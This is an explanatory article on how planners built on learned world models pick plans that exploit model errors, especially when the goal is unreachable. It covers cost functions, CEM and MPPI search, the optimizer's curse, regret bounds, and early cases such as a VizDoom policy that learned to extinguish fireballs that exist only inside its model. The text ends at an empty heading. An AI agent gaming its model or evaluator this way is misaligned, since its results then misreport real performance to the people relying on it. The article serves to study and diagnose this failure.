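# How planners exploit errors in learned world models when a goal cannot be reached

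## How a planner chooses actions with a learned world model

In robotics and machine learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when a robot or simulated agent acts in it. Engineers train it on recordings of past behavior. A separate program, the planner, uses the model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. The user supplies the goal as an image, and can set a new task by changing the image without retraining the model.

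The planner relies on the model's predictions being right. If the model is wrong about where an action sequence leads, the planner may choose that sequence over one that works. This should be more likely when no action can reach the goal, because the planner then has no working sequence to choose instead. But most measurements so far come from simulations in which the agent could reach the goal.

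### From images to a cost

A world model of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns a camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The predictor takes an embedding and an action and outputs an estimate of the next embedding. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the pair as

z_t = enc(o_t)  and  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t),

where o_t is the image at time t, a_t is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. Training needs only recorded images and actions, with no rewards. It shrinks the squared difference between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the image that actually came next. If the encoder learns at the same time, this objective has a useless solution: give every image the same embedding, and prediction becomes perfect. Maes and colleagues prevent that with a second loss term that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian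 distribution. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, avoid the problem by taking an encoder that already exists and leaving it unchanged.

To evaluate a plan, the program encodes the current image and feeds the result to the predictor along with the plan's first action. The output goes back in with the next action, and so on until the plan ends at a final predicted embedding ẑ_H. The program also encodes the goal image, which gives z_g. The cost of the plan is the squared distance between the two:

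C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².

The planner scores a plan only by this latent distance at the plan's end, so a violent route and a gentle one get the same score if their predicted final embeddings match. Some systems measure the distance differently. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), for example, describes a robot planner that uses the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences.

A goal that is close in latent space may still take many actions to reach. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that even perfect prediction does not determine which goals are close. Stretching the embedding space along some direction, and adjusting both networks to match, keeps every prediction exact. But the stretch can reverse which of two goals is closer to the current state, provided the two do not lie along the same line from it. A model can therefore predict well and still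 give the planner a poor measure of progress.

### Searching for a plan

In the standard setup for two widely used models, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel (LeWM), each prediction step covers a block of five environment actions, and a plan has five blocks, or 25 actions. For an agent that moves in two dimensions, each action is two numbers, so the planner has to choose 50 numbers. There are too many combinations to try them all, so planners sample candidate plans.

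The most common sampler is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, give the settings of the released planner, and it works as follows:

1. Start from a Gaussian distribution over plans, with mean zero and variance one.
2. Draw 300 plans from it.
3. Run each plan through the predictor and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest plans, the "elites".
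5. Reset the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 2.

After 30 iterations the planner returns the mean of the distribution. That comes to 9,000 predicted futures for one decision.

In a toy example of one iteration, the embedding is just the agent's position on a line. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 3, and each action is a number added to the agent's position. The planner draws six plans of two actions each and keeps two.

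| Plan | Actions | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −1.0 | −0.5 | 12.25 |
| B | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| C | −0.3, 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.76 |
| D | 0.8, 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| E | −1.1, −0.2 | −1.3 | 18.49 |
| F | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.29 |

The search keeps B and D. Their mean is (1.0, 0.9), and their standard deviations are 0.2 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The next six plans come from that narrower distribution, and most are nearer the goal than the first six. The mean plan would end at 1.9, at a cost of 1.21, which is worse than D, but the gap closes as the distribution narrows. However, after one round the first action already varies so little that the search will probably never try a plan that begins by moving left. Maes and colleagues point out that CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost has several local minima.

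Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples and scores plans in the same way, but then averages all of them instead of discarding those with high predicted cost. Each plan's weight is usually proportional to exp(−C/λ), so it falls as the predicted cost C rises, and λ sets how steeply. With λ = 1 in the toy case, D gets 78% of the weight, B gets 21%, and the other four share about 1%. The average is roughly (0.87, 1.18), and the planner samples around it in the next round. Implementations differ in which plan they execute. Tian and colleagues ran MPPI on a model named JEPA-WM, whose release executes one of the sampled plans. Executing a sampled plan solved 56% of their problems on a navigation task, compared with 60% for the averaged plan.

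### Replanning

Most systems execute only part of a plan, then take a new image and search again from there, a loop called model-predictive control. Replanning limits the effect of the model's prediction errors, which grow with each step it predicts from its own output.

Planners differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) execute one action and replan. Maes and colleagues execute all 25 planned actions before replanning and allow 50 actions on most tasks, so the agent plans twice per attempt. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that when the controller executes only part of a plan, the cost scores a final state from the part it never directly executes. On two standard tasks, they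 repaired planning by scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much replanning improved DINO-WM's success rate, using 50 simulated problems per task. The rate rose from 0.80 to 0.98 in a maze, from 0.74 to 0.96 in a two-room task, and from 0.86 to 0.90 in a pushing task. The agent could reach the goals in these tasks. Replanning helps when the new image contains information that the model can use. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through an obstacle, the planner may just repeat the same search with the same error after receiving a new image of the agent in front of it.

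The loop also changes how long each search runs, which matters when comparing results. Tian and colleagues note that the released replanning protocol for the two-room task stops each search after 10 iterations instead of 30. Maes and colleagues likewise report in their implementation notes that they use 30 iterations for the pushing task and at most 10 for the other tasks.

### The models and the tasks

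DINO-WM and LeWM are two of the four models that recur in this literature. DINO-WM encodes images with DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large and varied collection of pictures, and trains only the predictor. It keeps a separate embedding for each of 196 patches of the image, about 75,000 numbers in total. LeWM is much smaller. It learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, compresses each image to 192 numbers, and plans up to 48 times faster.

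*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced JEPA-WM. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts embeddings instead of pixels. Like DINO-WM, JEPA-WM puts a predictor that takes actions as input on top of a pretrained visual encoder (*VJEPA*, 2026). V-JEPA 2-AC is the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, which Meta pretrained on video. It too compares predicted embeddings with the embedding of a goal image, and its developers have run it on physical robot arms.

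The tasks are mostly small simulations:

- **PushT**: a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block on a flat surface until block and pusher both match the goal image. The pusher cannot pull, so a bad shove can take several moves to undo.
- **Wall**, from the DINO-WM release: an agent must get from one room to another through a door in the wall between them.
- **TwoRoom**, from the LeWM evaluation: the same idea with different data. The training runs head for the door and then for the target, whereas the Wall data consist of random movement.
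- **Cube**: a robot arm must pick up a cube and set it down at a target position.
- **Metaworld**: a collection of simulated tabletop jobs for a robot arm, such as reaching for a point, pressing a button or opening a drawer.

Maes and colleagues draw the start and the goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 steps apart on TwoRoom and Cube, so that the goal is reachable. Zhou and colleagues sample PushT goals that can be reached within 25 steps. Success rates on these benchmarks therefore measure how well planners perform when the goal is reachable.

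### Predicted cost and true cost

The cost that the planner minimizes is a prediction. Executing the same plan produces a real final image, and encoding that image gives a second number to set beside the first. For a plan a,

predicted cost:  ĉ(a) = ‖ẑ_H(a) − z_g‖²
true cost:  c(a) = ‖enc(o_H(a)) − z_g‖²,

where o_H(a) is the image after execution. During the search the planner has only ĉ.

In the Wall task, suppose the agent is in the left room and the goal is in the right. One candidate plan goes through the door and ends near the goal, with a predicted cost of 0.3 and a true cost of 0.4 (the numbers are invented). Another goes straight at the wall. The model predicts that the agent will pass through the wall and reach the goal, at a cost of 0.1, but in the simulator the agent stops at the wall and the true cost is 5. The planner picks this second plan because its predicted cost is lower.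 This is an example of model exploitation, which means selecting a plan because the model underestimates its true cost. If the model predicts that the chosen plan reaches the goal and execution fails, the plan is adversarial, a term that Tian and colleagues borrow from images optimized to fool a classifier.

In a reported example with DINO-WM on the Wall task, after 10 iterations CEM had a plan that reached the goal. After 30 iterations, the model predicted that the new plan would also succeed, but the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall. Such reversals are common for some combinations of model and task.

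Some failures at a wall come from the distance measure rather than the predictor. Suppose the agent stops directly across the wall from the goal, as the model correctly predicted. The image of the agent there looks like the goal image, so both costs can be low even though the agent is in the wrong room. Mylonas and Spyropoulos isolated this fault by rendering the agent at every legal position and comparing each image with the goal image, without using the predictor. Away from the goal, the latent distance could be smaller at a spot across the wall than at positions closer to the door.

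### Three kinds of difficult goal

"Unreachable" can mean two different things, and a third difficulty is easy to confuse with both.

A goal may be physically impossible, such as an image of the agent embedded in the wall or of a cube hanging in mid-air with the gripper elsewhere. The planner will still return a plan, because some candidate always has the lowest cost and nothing in the loop checks whether the goal is possible. If the toy line had a solid wall at position 1, the goal at 3 would be impossible to reach and no plan could have a true cost below 4. But if the predictor had never learned about the wall, the table would not change. D would still have a predicted cost of 0.64, and more iterations would bring the plan's predicted cost close to zero. D's true cost would be no worse than that of the other plans, since none can get closer to the goal than the wall. Whether the error does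 harm depends on what pushing against the wall does to the robot, and the cost has no term for that.

A goal may instead be reachable but too far away for one plan. Sommer and Schilling tested CEM with LeWM on 25-step and 100-step versions of TwoRoom, limiting every plan to 25 actions. The success rate was 84.0% on the 25-step version and 13.3% on the 100-step version. When they replaced the latent distance with a learned estimate of the steps remaining, the rates were 100.0% and 73.0%. The world model was the same, so much of the loss must have come from the scoring. However, with PLDM, a related world model, the learned estimate did not improve CEM's success rate on the 100-step version (49.3%, against 52.0% with latent distance). Mylonas and Spyropoulos explain that a detour through a door can first raise the latent distance. If the plan ends before the distance drops again, the necessary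 first moves score worse than staying still. A longer plan would include the later drop, but it would require a larger search and accumulate more prediction error.

Last, the goal may be reachable but its image unlike the training data (out-of-distribution). Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this case by using DINO-WM to gather particles into a square, with fewer than half as many particles as in training. The average mismatch between the final and desired particle positions (the Chamfer distance) was 0.63, against 0.26 with the usual number. DINO-WM still beat every alternative they tried, the best of which scored 0.86. They suggest that each small image patch still resembled the training data even though the whole image did not. The starting images were as unfamiliar as the goal images, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from the goal images alone.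 If the encoder maps a goal image to the wrong z_g, even the true cost won't reveal the error, because the predicted and true costs both measure the distance to that z_g. The error can be detected only by checking the actual positions of the objects.

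## Why minimizing predicted distance favors model errors

For any plan a, the predicted cost equals the true cost plus an error:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a).

A negative ε(a) means that the model underestimates the plan's cost. The planner ranks plans by the sum alone, so a plan can come first because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. If a bad plan b competes with a good plan g, the planner picks b whenever

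ε(g) − ε(b) > c(b) − c(g).

For the planner to pick b over g, the errors must favor b by more than g's true advantage. This may be rare when the planner compares only two plans, but when it compares thousands, the model only has to underestimate one plan's distance to the goal by a large enough amount.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they rank projects by estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate averages 0.85, although the chosen alternative is worth zero.

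For costs the signs flip, and the derivation is short. Let a* be the plan with the lowest true cost and â the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so that ĉ(â) ≤ ĉ(a*). Now average over the errors. If they have mean zero, ĉ(a*) averages to c(a*), because a* depends only on the true costs. Therefore

E ĉ(â) ≤ c(a*) ≤ E c(â).

On average, the model's predicted distance for the chosen plan is no greater than the best plan's true distance from the goal, and executing the chosen plan ends at least that far away. This bias toward underestimating distance comes from choosing the plan with the lowest prediction, since the error for a plan picked at random would average zero.

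The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some simulated figures, but this result still holds.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, apply this reasoning to planners that use visual world models. They assume that the errors have mean zero and do not depend on the true costs, and that the candidate plans were fixed without regard to the errors. They also assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that extreme errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For N candidates they then prove

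E c(â) − c(a*) ≤ 2σ√(2 ln N).

The proof starts from ĉ(â) ≤ ĉ(a*), which rearranges to c(â) − c(a*) ≤ ε(a*) − ε(â). The right side is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors, each of which is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) from zero. The number of candidates matters much less than the size of the errors. Going from 300 plans to 9,000 raises the square root only from 3.4 to 4.3. An error that all candidates share cancels because it shifts every cost by the same amount, so σ measures only the part of the error that varies from plan to plan.

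CEM evaluates 9,000 plans for one decision. If every plan had a true distance to the goal of 1.0, and the prediction errors were independent, zero-mean Gaussians with standard deviation 0.1, the most negative error would be about 3.8 standard deviations below zero. The lowest predicted distance would therefore be about 0.62.

| Plans compared | Average predicted cost of the cheapest | Its true cost |
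|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

More search lowers the predicted cost of the chosen plan but not its true cost. Suppose the pool also holds one better plan. The planner picks it a little under nine times in ten if its true cost is 0.5, but only about one time in five if its true cost is 0.7, even though 0.7 is still better than every competitor's true cost by three standard deviations of the prediction error.

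### Where CEM departs from the error model

Jia and colleagues state that none of their conditions holds for CEM in practice. CEM uses the predicted costs of earlier candidates to choose later ones. Real model errors do not average zero, they depend on the actions, and they grow with distance from the training data. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their bounds as hypotheses to test on the planner.

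If the errors were independent from one plan to the next, CEM could not exploit them. In the example above, the 30 elites would be a random tenth of the 300 samples, because only luck would separate them from the rest. Their mean would be a new plan with a new error, and its predicted cost would be back near 1.0. The mean would still drift, because each refit moves the mean of every action by about 1/√30, or 0.18, of the current standard deviation. Over 30 iterations these random steps would add up to nearly one standard deviation of the starting distribution, so the planner would return something close to a random plan.

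The errors of a neural network are different, because similar plans get similar predictions. If the model underestimates one plan's distance to the goal, it probably does the same for neighboring plans. Several of them enter the elite set, the refit moves the sampling distribution toward them, and more of the next 300 samples fall in the same region. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) describes how a selection error in one iteration becomes a coverage problem in the next. The model's predictions determine which plan CEM returns and, through each refit, which plans it tries next. Once the distribution has narrowed around a region where the model underestimates distance, a good plan elsewhere may never be sampled.

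Tian and colleagues measured how this effect develops during a search with DINO-WM on the Wall task. They executed 50 candidate plans from a given iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, the true costs of two candidates differed on average by 85% as much as their predicted costs. At iteration 20 they differed by only 44% as much, so CEM was by then ranking plans more by model error than by true cost.

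They also traced the Wall errors to the released data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learns both rates and underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The failing plans exploit this with actions that are too large. Because this error has a direction, unlike the symmetric noise of the error model, drawing fresh samples does not cancel it.

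### A bound that needs no probabilities

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound that makes no assumption about how the errors arise. Let G be the largest gap |ĉ(a) − c(a)| over all candidates, and call the true cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best candidate the regret. Then

c(â) − c(a*) ≤ 2G.

The proof takes three steps:

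1. c(â) ≤ ĉ(â) + G, because no prediction is off by more than G.
2. ĉ(â) ≤ ĉ(a*), because the planner chose the lowest predicted cost.
3. ĉ(a*) ≤ c(a*) + G, again because no prediction is off by more than G.

Chaining the inequalities gives c(â) ≤ c(a*) + 2G. You et al. state the theorem for the distance rather than its square, but the same argument applies to both.

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose a good plan has true cost 0.5 and a bad plan has true cost 0.9, and the model predicts 0.7 for both. The prediction error is 0.2 for each plan. If the planner breaks the tie in favor of the bad plan, the regret is 0.4, twice the error.

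The theorem involves no randomness, so it still holds when CEM samples adaptively. However, CEM usually executes the mean of its final distribution, whose predicted cost may be higher than the best sample's. If it is higher by η, and the prediction for the mean is also within G of the truth, the same steps give a bound of 2G + η. Regret is measured against a*, the best of the candidates the planner considered, so if CEM never samples a working plan, the robot can fail even with zero regret.

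You et al. conclude that the sole objective for control is to make predicted cost agree with true cost. That goes further than the theorem. If a model added 5 to every predicted cost, G would be 5 and the planner's choices would not change. The planner needs the predicted costs to rank plans correctly, at least near the top. The intermediate step in the proof by Jia et al. reflects this better because it bounds the regret by the largest error minus the smallest, so a shared offset cancels.

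### Holes, and why validation error misses them

The two directions of error do not do the same damage. If the model overestimates a bad plan, the planner merely avoids it. You and colleagues call a bad plan with a low predicted cost a hole, and define the depth of the deepest hole as the largest underestimate among the candidates. Their sharper bound is

c(â) − c(a*) ≤ [ĉ(a*) − c(a*)] + hole depth.

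In the earlier Wall example, the plan through the door had a predicted cost of 0.3 and a true cost of 0.4, and the plan straight at the wall had a predicted cost of 0.1 and a true cost of 5. The hole is 4.9 deep (5 − 0.1) and the bracket is −0.1 (0.3 − 0.4), so the bound is 4.8. The actual regret is 4.6. Overestimates can also cause regret. If the model overestimates the cost of the best plan, the planner can choose a mediocre plan whose cost the model predicts correctly. The bracket in the inequality from You et al. covers this case, although they write that only underestimates affect the regret.

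Engineers usually judge a world model by its validation error, which is the average prediction error on recordings held back from training. This average can be low even when the model makes large errors in a small region. Suppose the squared error is 1.0 on one percent of the recorded transitions and zero on the rest, so that the average is 0.01. A planner that searches entirely within that one percent meets an average error of 1.0. In general, if the planner visits no region more than w times as often as it appears in the data, its average error is at most w times the validation error. In this example, w is 100. If the planner searches a region with no recordings, the validation error places no limit on the error there.

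A model can reproduce every recorded transition exactly and still predict anything for an action that is not in the data. If no recording shows the agent pushing against a wall, a model that predicts the agent will pass through the wall may have zero validation error. According to You and colleagues, training on longer predicted sequences doesn't help by itself, because those sequences also come from the data.

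They also argue that holes require a nonlinear predictor. With a linear one, the predicted cost is bowl-shaped with only one minimum, but that minimum can still be in the wrong place. For example, a predictor that adds each action to the agent's position is linear, and it predicts that the agent can move straight through walls.

The more detailed part of the theory assumes that the learned model is linear in the current embedding and the action, and that its error in one step is at most δ₀ + L·r, where r is the distance from the training data. These errors accumulate along the predicted sequence. If each step increased earlier errors by 20%, five steps with the same error would add up to 7.4 times that error instead of 5 times. The resulting bound on regret grows with L and with how far the sampled actions take the system from the training data.

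You and colleagues checked the bound on small artificial systems. The regret was zero when the system was linear or when the actions kept it near the data. In two systems where neither condition held, the regret was 0.61 and 11.9, while the bound allowed 20.5 and 564. The bound therefore held, but it was more than thirty times the actual regret. The planners in the rest of this literature use nonlinear networks, so these formulas give no guarantee for them. The theorem about the largest gap and the argument about validation error still apply, because neither depends on linearity.

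### Does validation error predict success?

Validation error could still be useful in practice without a guarantee. To test this, You et al. trained small world models on TwoRoom and PushT with either a one-step prediction loss or a multi-step one, using three random seeds for each combination. They planned with CEM and compared each model's validation loss with its success rate.

Validation loss and success rate were almost uncorrelated across all runs, with a rank correlation of 0.024. A rollout-fidelity score, which measures how well the predicted trajectory matches the executed one on states that the planner's own actions reach, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. On PushT, three models trained with the one-step loss had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation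 loss succeeded in 90% of episodes, while the one saved an epoch earlier succeeded in 98%.

These numbers fit the theory, but there are few of them. If the correlations cover the twelve runs in the comparison, their rough 95% intervals overlap, running from about −0.56 to 0.59 for the correlation of 0.024 and from about 0.07 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.62. You et al. ask for a replication with five seeds, and they report that choosing models by the fidelity score did no better than choosing them by success. One result also fits their theory less well. The theory predicts that training on several predicted steps leaves success unchanged, but on PushT success rose from 84.7% to 91.3% with this training. One weak seed explains part of that rise.

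Most of the goals must have been reachable for success rates to be this high. The experiments don't show whether validation error is more or less informative about a planner whose goal can't be reached.

### What an unreachable goal adds

A reachable goal partly protects the planner from model errors. A plan that reaches the goal has a true squared distance near zero, and a squared distance cannot be negative. If the model predicts that plan's outcome accurately, a plan whose outcome it mispredicts can have only a slightly lower predicted distance.

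Suppose a plan's true distance from the goal is 1.2, but the model underestimates it by 0.8 and predicts 0.4. If a genuine plan has a predicted distance of 0.05, the planner chooses the genuine plan. It would choose the false plan only if the model underestimated that plan's distance by more than 1.15. If the goal is unreachable and the best available plan has a distance of 1.0, which the model predicts correctly, the planner chooses the false plan with the same error of 0.8. Any underestimate greater than 0.2 would have been enough, because the best alternative is now much farther from the goal.

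More generally, let m be the lowest true cost that any plan can attain. Any predicted cost below m must be an error, because no plan has a true cost that low. When the goal is reachable, m is about zero, which leaves almost no room for such errors. When m is 1.0, every predicted cost between 0 and 1.0 is wrong, and the planner searches for the lowest one. The 9,000 equal plans were a simplified case of this, in which the planner always chooses the plan whose cost is most underestimated. Those errors would stop mattering if the planner could also choose a plan that really reached the goal and had a predicted cost of 0.05. The planner can't detect these errors by checking for predicted costs below m, because it has no access to the value of m.

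The protection also depends on the model predicting the genuine plan well, because otherwise the planner can prefer a plan that fails even when the goal is reachable. Jia and colleagues scored known solutions to short Metaworld tasks, all with a true cost of zero. Where CEM failed, the median predicted cost of these solutions was 0.58, against 0.32 for the plans that CEM preferred.

Measured by distance to the goal, though, exploitation does less damage when the goal is unreachable. In the example, the false plan ends at a distance of 1.2 and the best alternative at 1.0, so the regret is only 0.2. If the goal had been reachable, the same mistake would have produced a regret of more than 1.1. But the planner's objective has no term for rough motion. If a model's largest underestimates occur for unusually large actions, as on Wall, the planner may choose rough plans even when the regret is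 small.

There is also a case in which an unreachable goal does no harm. Suppose the goal image shows a cube hanging in mid-air, and the model only ever predicts embeddings close to those of scenes that the robot can really produce. If every predicted embedding lies within a distance δ of such a scene, the triangle inequality gives

√ĉ(a) ≥ √m − δ.

With m = 1.0 and δ = 0.1, no plan can have a predicted cost below 0.81. The planner may then choose the nearest state the robot can reach, such as one with the cube on the table under the goal position, and stop there.

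This protection works because no real scene resembles the goal. It fails for a goal that looks ordinary but cannot be reached, such as the far side of a wall with a closed door. The training data may contain many images of an agent standing there, so the model can easily predict that state, and a single false transition through the wall brings the predicted distance to nearly zero. This suggests that an ordinary-looking unreachable goal is more dangerous than an absurd one, but this inference from the geometry still needs to be tested.

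Goals beyond the planning horizon can cause failure even without model error. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five control steps ahead on sixteen simulated Metaworld tasks, and replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success fell from 92% to 41% as they moved the target from five steps ahead to twenty. They explain that when the target lies beyond the predicted sequence, good and poor candidate plans can end at similar distances from it.

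With the target twenty steps ahead, planning with the learned model succeeded in 40% of episodes, almost the same as with the simulator. Prediction errors therefore seem to have added few failures in this test once the goal was out of reach. With targets five steps ahead, the learned model reached 76%, well below the simulator's 92%. If unreachable goals always made errors more harmful, the gap should have been larger at twenty steps. The comparison is imperfect because Alrasheed and colleagues scored the simulator's outcomes by the physical positions of hand and objects and the model's by latent distance. Success rates also don't show whether a failed robot moved aimlessly near its starting point or did something violent. Still, these results are a reason not to blame every failure with a distant goal on model exploitation. If many candidates score nearly alike, CEM can drift to an almost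 random plan even without systematic errors.

### Narrow and wide regions of error

How strongly an underestimate affects a planner depends on how the planner searches and how much of the space of plans the error covers. Suppose the goal is unreachable, and the model predicts a cost of 1.0 for nearly all plans but falsely predicts 0.4 in one region. The table shows how much that region influences the next average for CEM with 30 elites out of 300 samples and for MPPI with weights exp(−ĉ/λ), averaged over many rounds of 300 samples each.

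| Samples in the false region | Share of CEM's elites | MPPI weight, λ = 1 | MPPI weight, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 93% | 17% | 98% |

CEM gives all elites the same weight, so a very large error counts no more than a moderate one. If only three of the 30 elites come from the false region, their mean probably lies outside it, and the search may lose the region as the distribution narrows. A planner that executed the sample with the smallest predicted distance would not have this protection. But when the region is wide enough to supply nearly all the elites, the mean lies among the false plans and the next samples cluster around it.

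With MPPI, how far the error lowers the predicted distance matters as well as how many plans it affects. A large λ spreads the weight over many plans and reduces the influence of the false region. A small λ concentrates the weight on the plans with the lowest predicted distances, so even a few samples from the false region can dominate the average. But in the narrowest case in the table, about three rounds in four contain no sample from that region. Neither MPPI nor CEM is safer in general. On Wall with DINO-WM, MPPI's final plan failed on 68% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved, compared with 52% for CEM. On TwoRoom with LeWM, Tian and colleagues measured 7% for both.

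Gradient descent instead starts from one plan and repeatedly changes all the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. A narrow false region far from its path has no effect if the cost around it is flat, but close to its path, gradient descent can find errors that random sampling would almost never hit. Suppose a plan has 50 numbers and the predicted cost has a slope of 0.1 in each. Changing every number by 0.1 in the favorable direction lowers the predicted cost by 0.5. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by 0.07, and the best of 9,000 random attempts lowers it by about 0.26. CEM can close part of this gap through repeated refits, but gradient descent lowers the predicted cost by the full 0.5 in one step, whether or not the true cost also falls.

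*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that training a model to predict the next state does not ensure that its gradients are well behaved. The problem gets worse if the optimizer can also adjust a plan's intermediate states. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports that such an optimizer could make a tiny change to a state, so that it no longer matches any real scene, and the model would then predict reaching the target almost regardless of where the plan started. The paper's planner uses the model's gradient with respect to actions but not states. This prevents the optimizer from exploiting states this way, but it can still exploit errors in how the model responds to actions.

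## Early simulation experiments on learned dynamics

Researchers saw planners exploit learned models years before DINO-WM and LeWM appeared. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks. Most of them scored a plan by its return, the sum of the numerical rewards that the task gives at each step, instead of by distance to a goal image. A planner maximizes the return that the model predicts (the imagined return), so the harmful error here is an overestimate. When a planner exploits the model, the imagined return is well above the return that the same actions produce in the simulator.

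### Gradients through a learned model

In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) planned by gradient descent in a gridworld, a small map on which an agent moves north, south, east or west around obstacles to a goal. Their model, a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 episodes of random moves, predicted the next map and the reward. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle and −0.01 for any other step.

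Gradient descent needs continuous values, but a move is one of four options. Henaff and colleagues therefore wrote each move as four weights that add up to one, with north as (1, 0, 0, 0). During the search a move could be a mixture, such as half north and half east, and afterwards the program rounded each mixture to the nearest real move. The recordings contained only real moves, so the model was never trained on mixtures.

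Henaff and colleagues trained one model on the recorded moves and another on the same moves with random noise added. The planner solved 94.0% of the 8×8 maps and 66.4% of the 16×16 maps with the model trained on noisy moves, but 25.6% and 7.8% with the other. The moves it found in the model trained without noise resembled nothing in the training data, and the model predicted far too much reward for them. Henaff and colleagues compared these moves to images that a classifier mislabels with high confidence.

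In a smaller test, the data contained only the actions −1 and +1. Models trained with and without noise gave similar predictions at those two values, but between those values the model trained without noise predicted false peaks and dips in cost. Validation on recorded actions would barely have distinguished the two models.

The comparison isolates the effect of the noise, but exploitation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Noise also smooths the predicted cost, so gradient descent gets stuck less often. In addition, rounding a mixture can spoil a plan even if the model predicted the mixture correctly. Henaff and colleagues do not report the average gap between imagined and obtained return, which would separate these causes. Jia and colleagues later separated similar causes for latent planners by checking how the planner's cost function ranks a known solution.

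### An agent trained inside its model

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy (a fixed rule that turns the agent's observations into actions) entirely inside a learned model, rather than planning online. They then tested the policy in the real game, a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 games is above 750.

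An encoder compressed each frame to 64 numbers. A recurrent network with about 1.7 million parameters predicted the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. Both learned from 10,000 games of random play. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search similar to CEM, to tune the policy for survival inside the model.

In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move so that it went out. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The policy also read the model's hidden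 state, so the search could find ways to manipulate the model's memory directly.

To counter this, they made the model more random. The network assigns probabilities to several possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
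| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | n/a | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures the policy nearly always survived to the end inside the model, but it did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The gap is about 1,900 steps, but at temperature 0.10 it is poor evidence of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the model's monsters never fire there, whatever the agent does. Almost any policy then gets a near-perfect score, so the scores can't guide the search, and the policy it returns is close to arbitrary. The extinguished fireballs are better evidence, because the agent had to find particular movements whose effects the model predicted wrongly, though Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often this happened.

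At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the real game than in the model because the noisy model was harder. The best temperature is uncertain, since the ± values describe the spread between games, not between separately trained policies. Choosing it also took trials in the real game, and a robot's operator may want to avoid comparable trials on the robot.

A planner could be more vulnerable to model errors than this policy was. The policy's trick had to work across many simulated games, but a planner searches again at each decision, so one false prediction starting from the current state is enough to mislead it.

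### Imagined and real reward during planning

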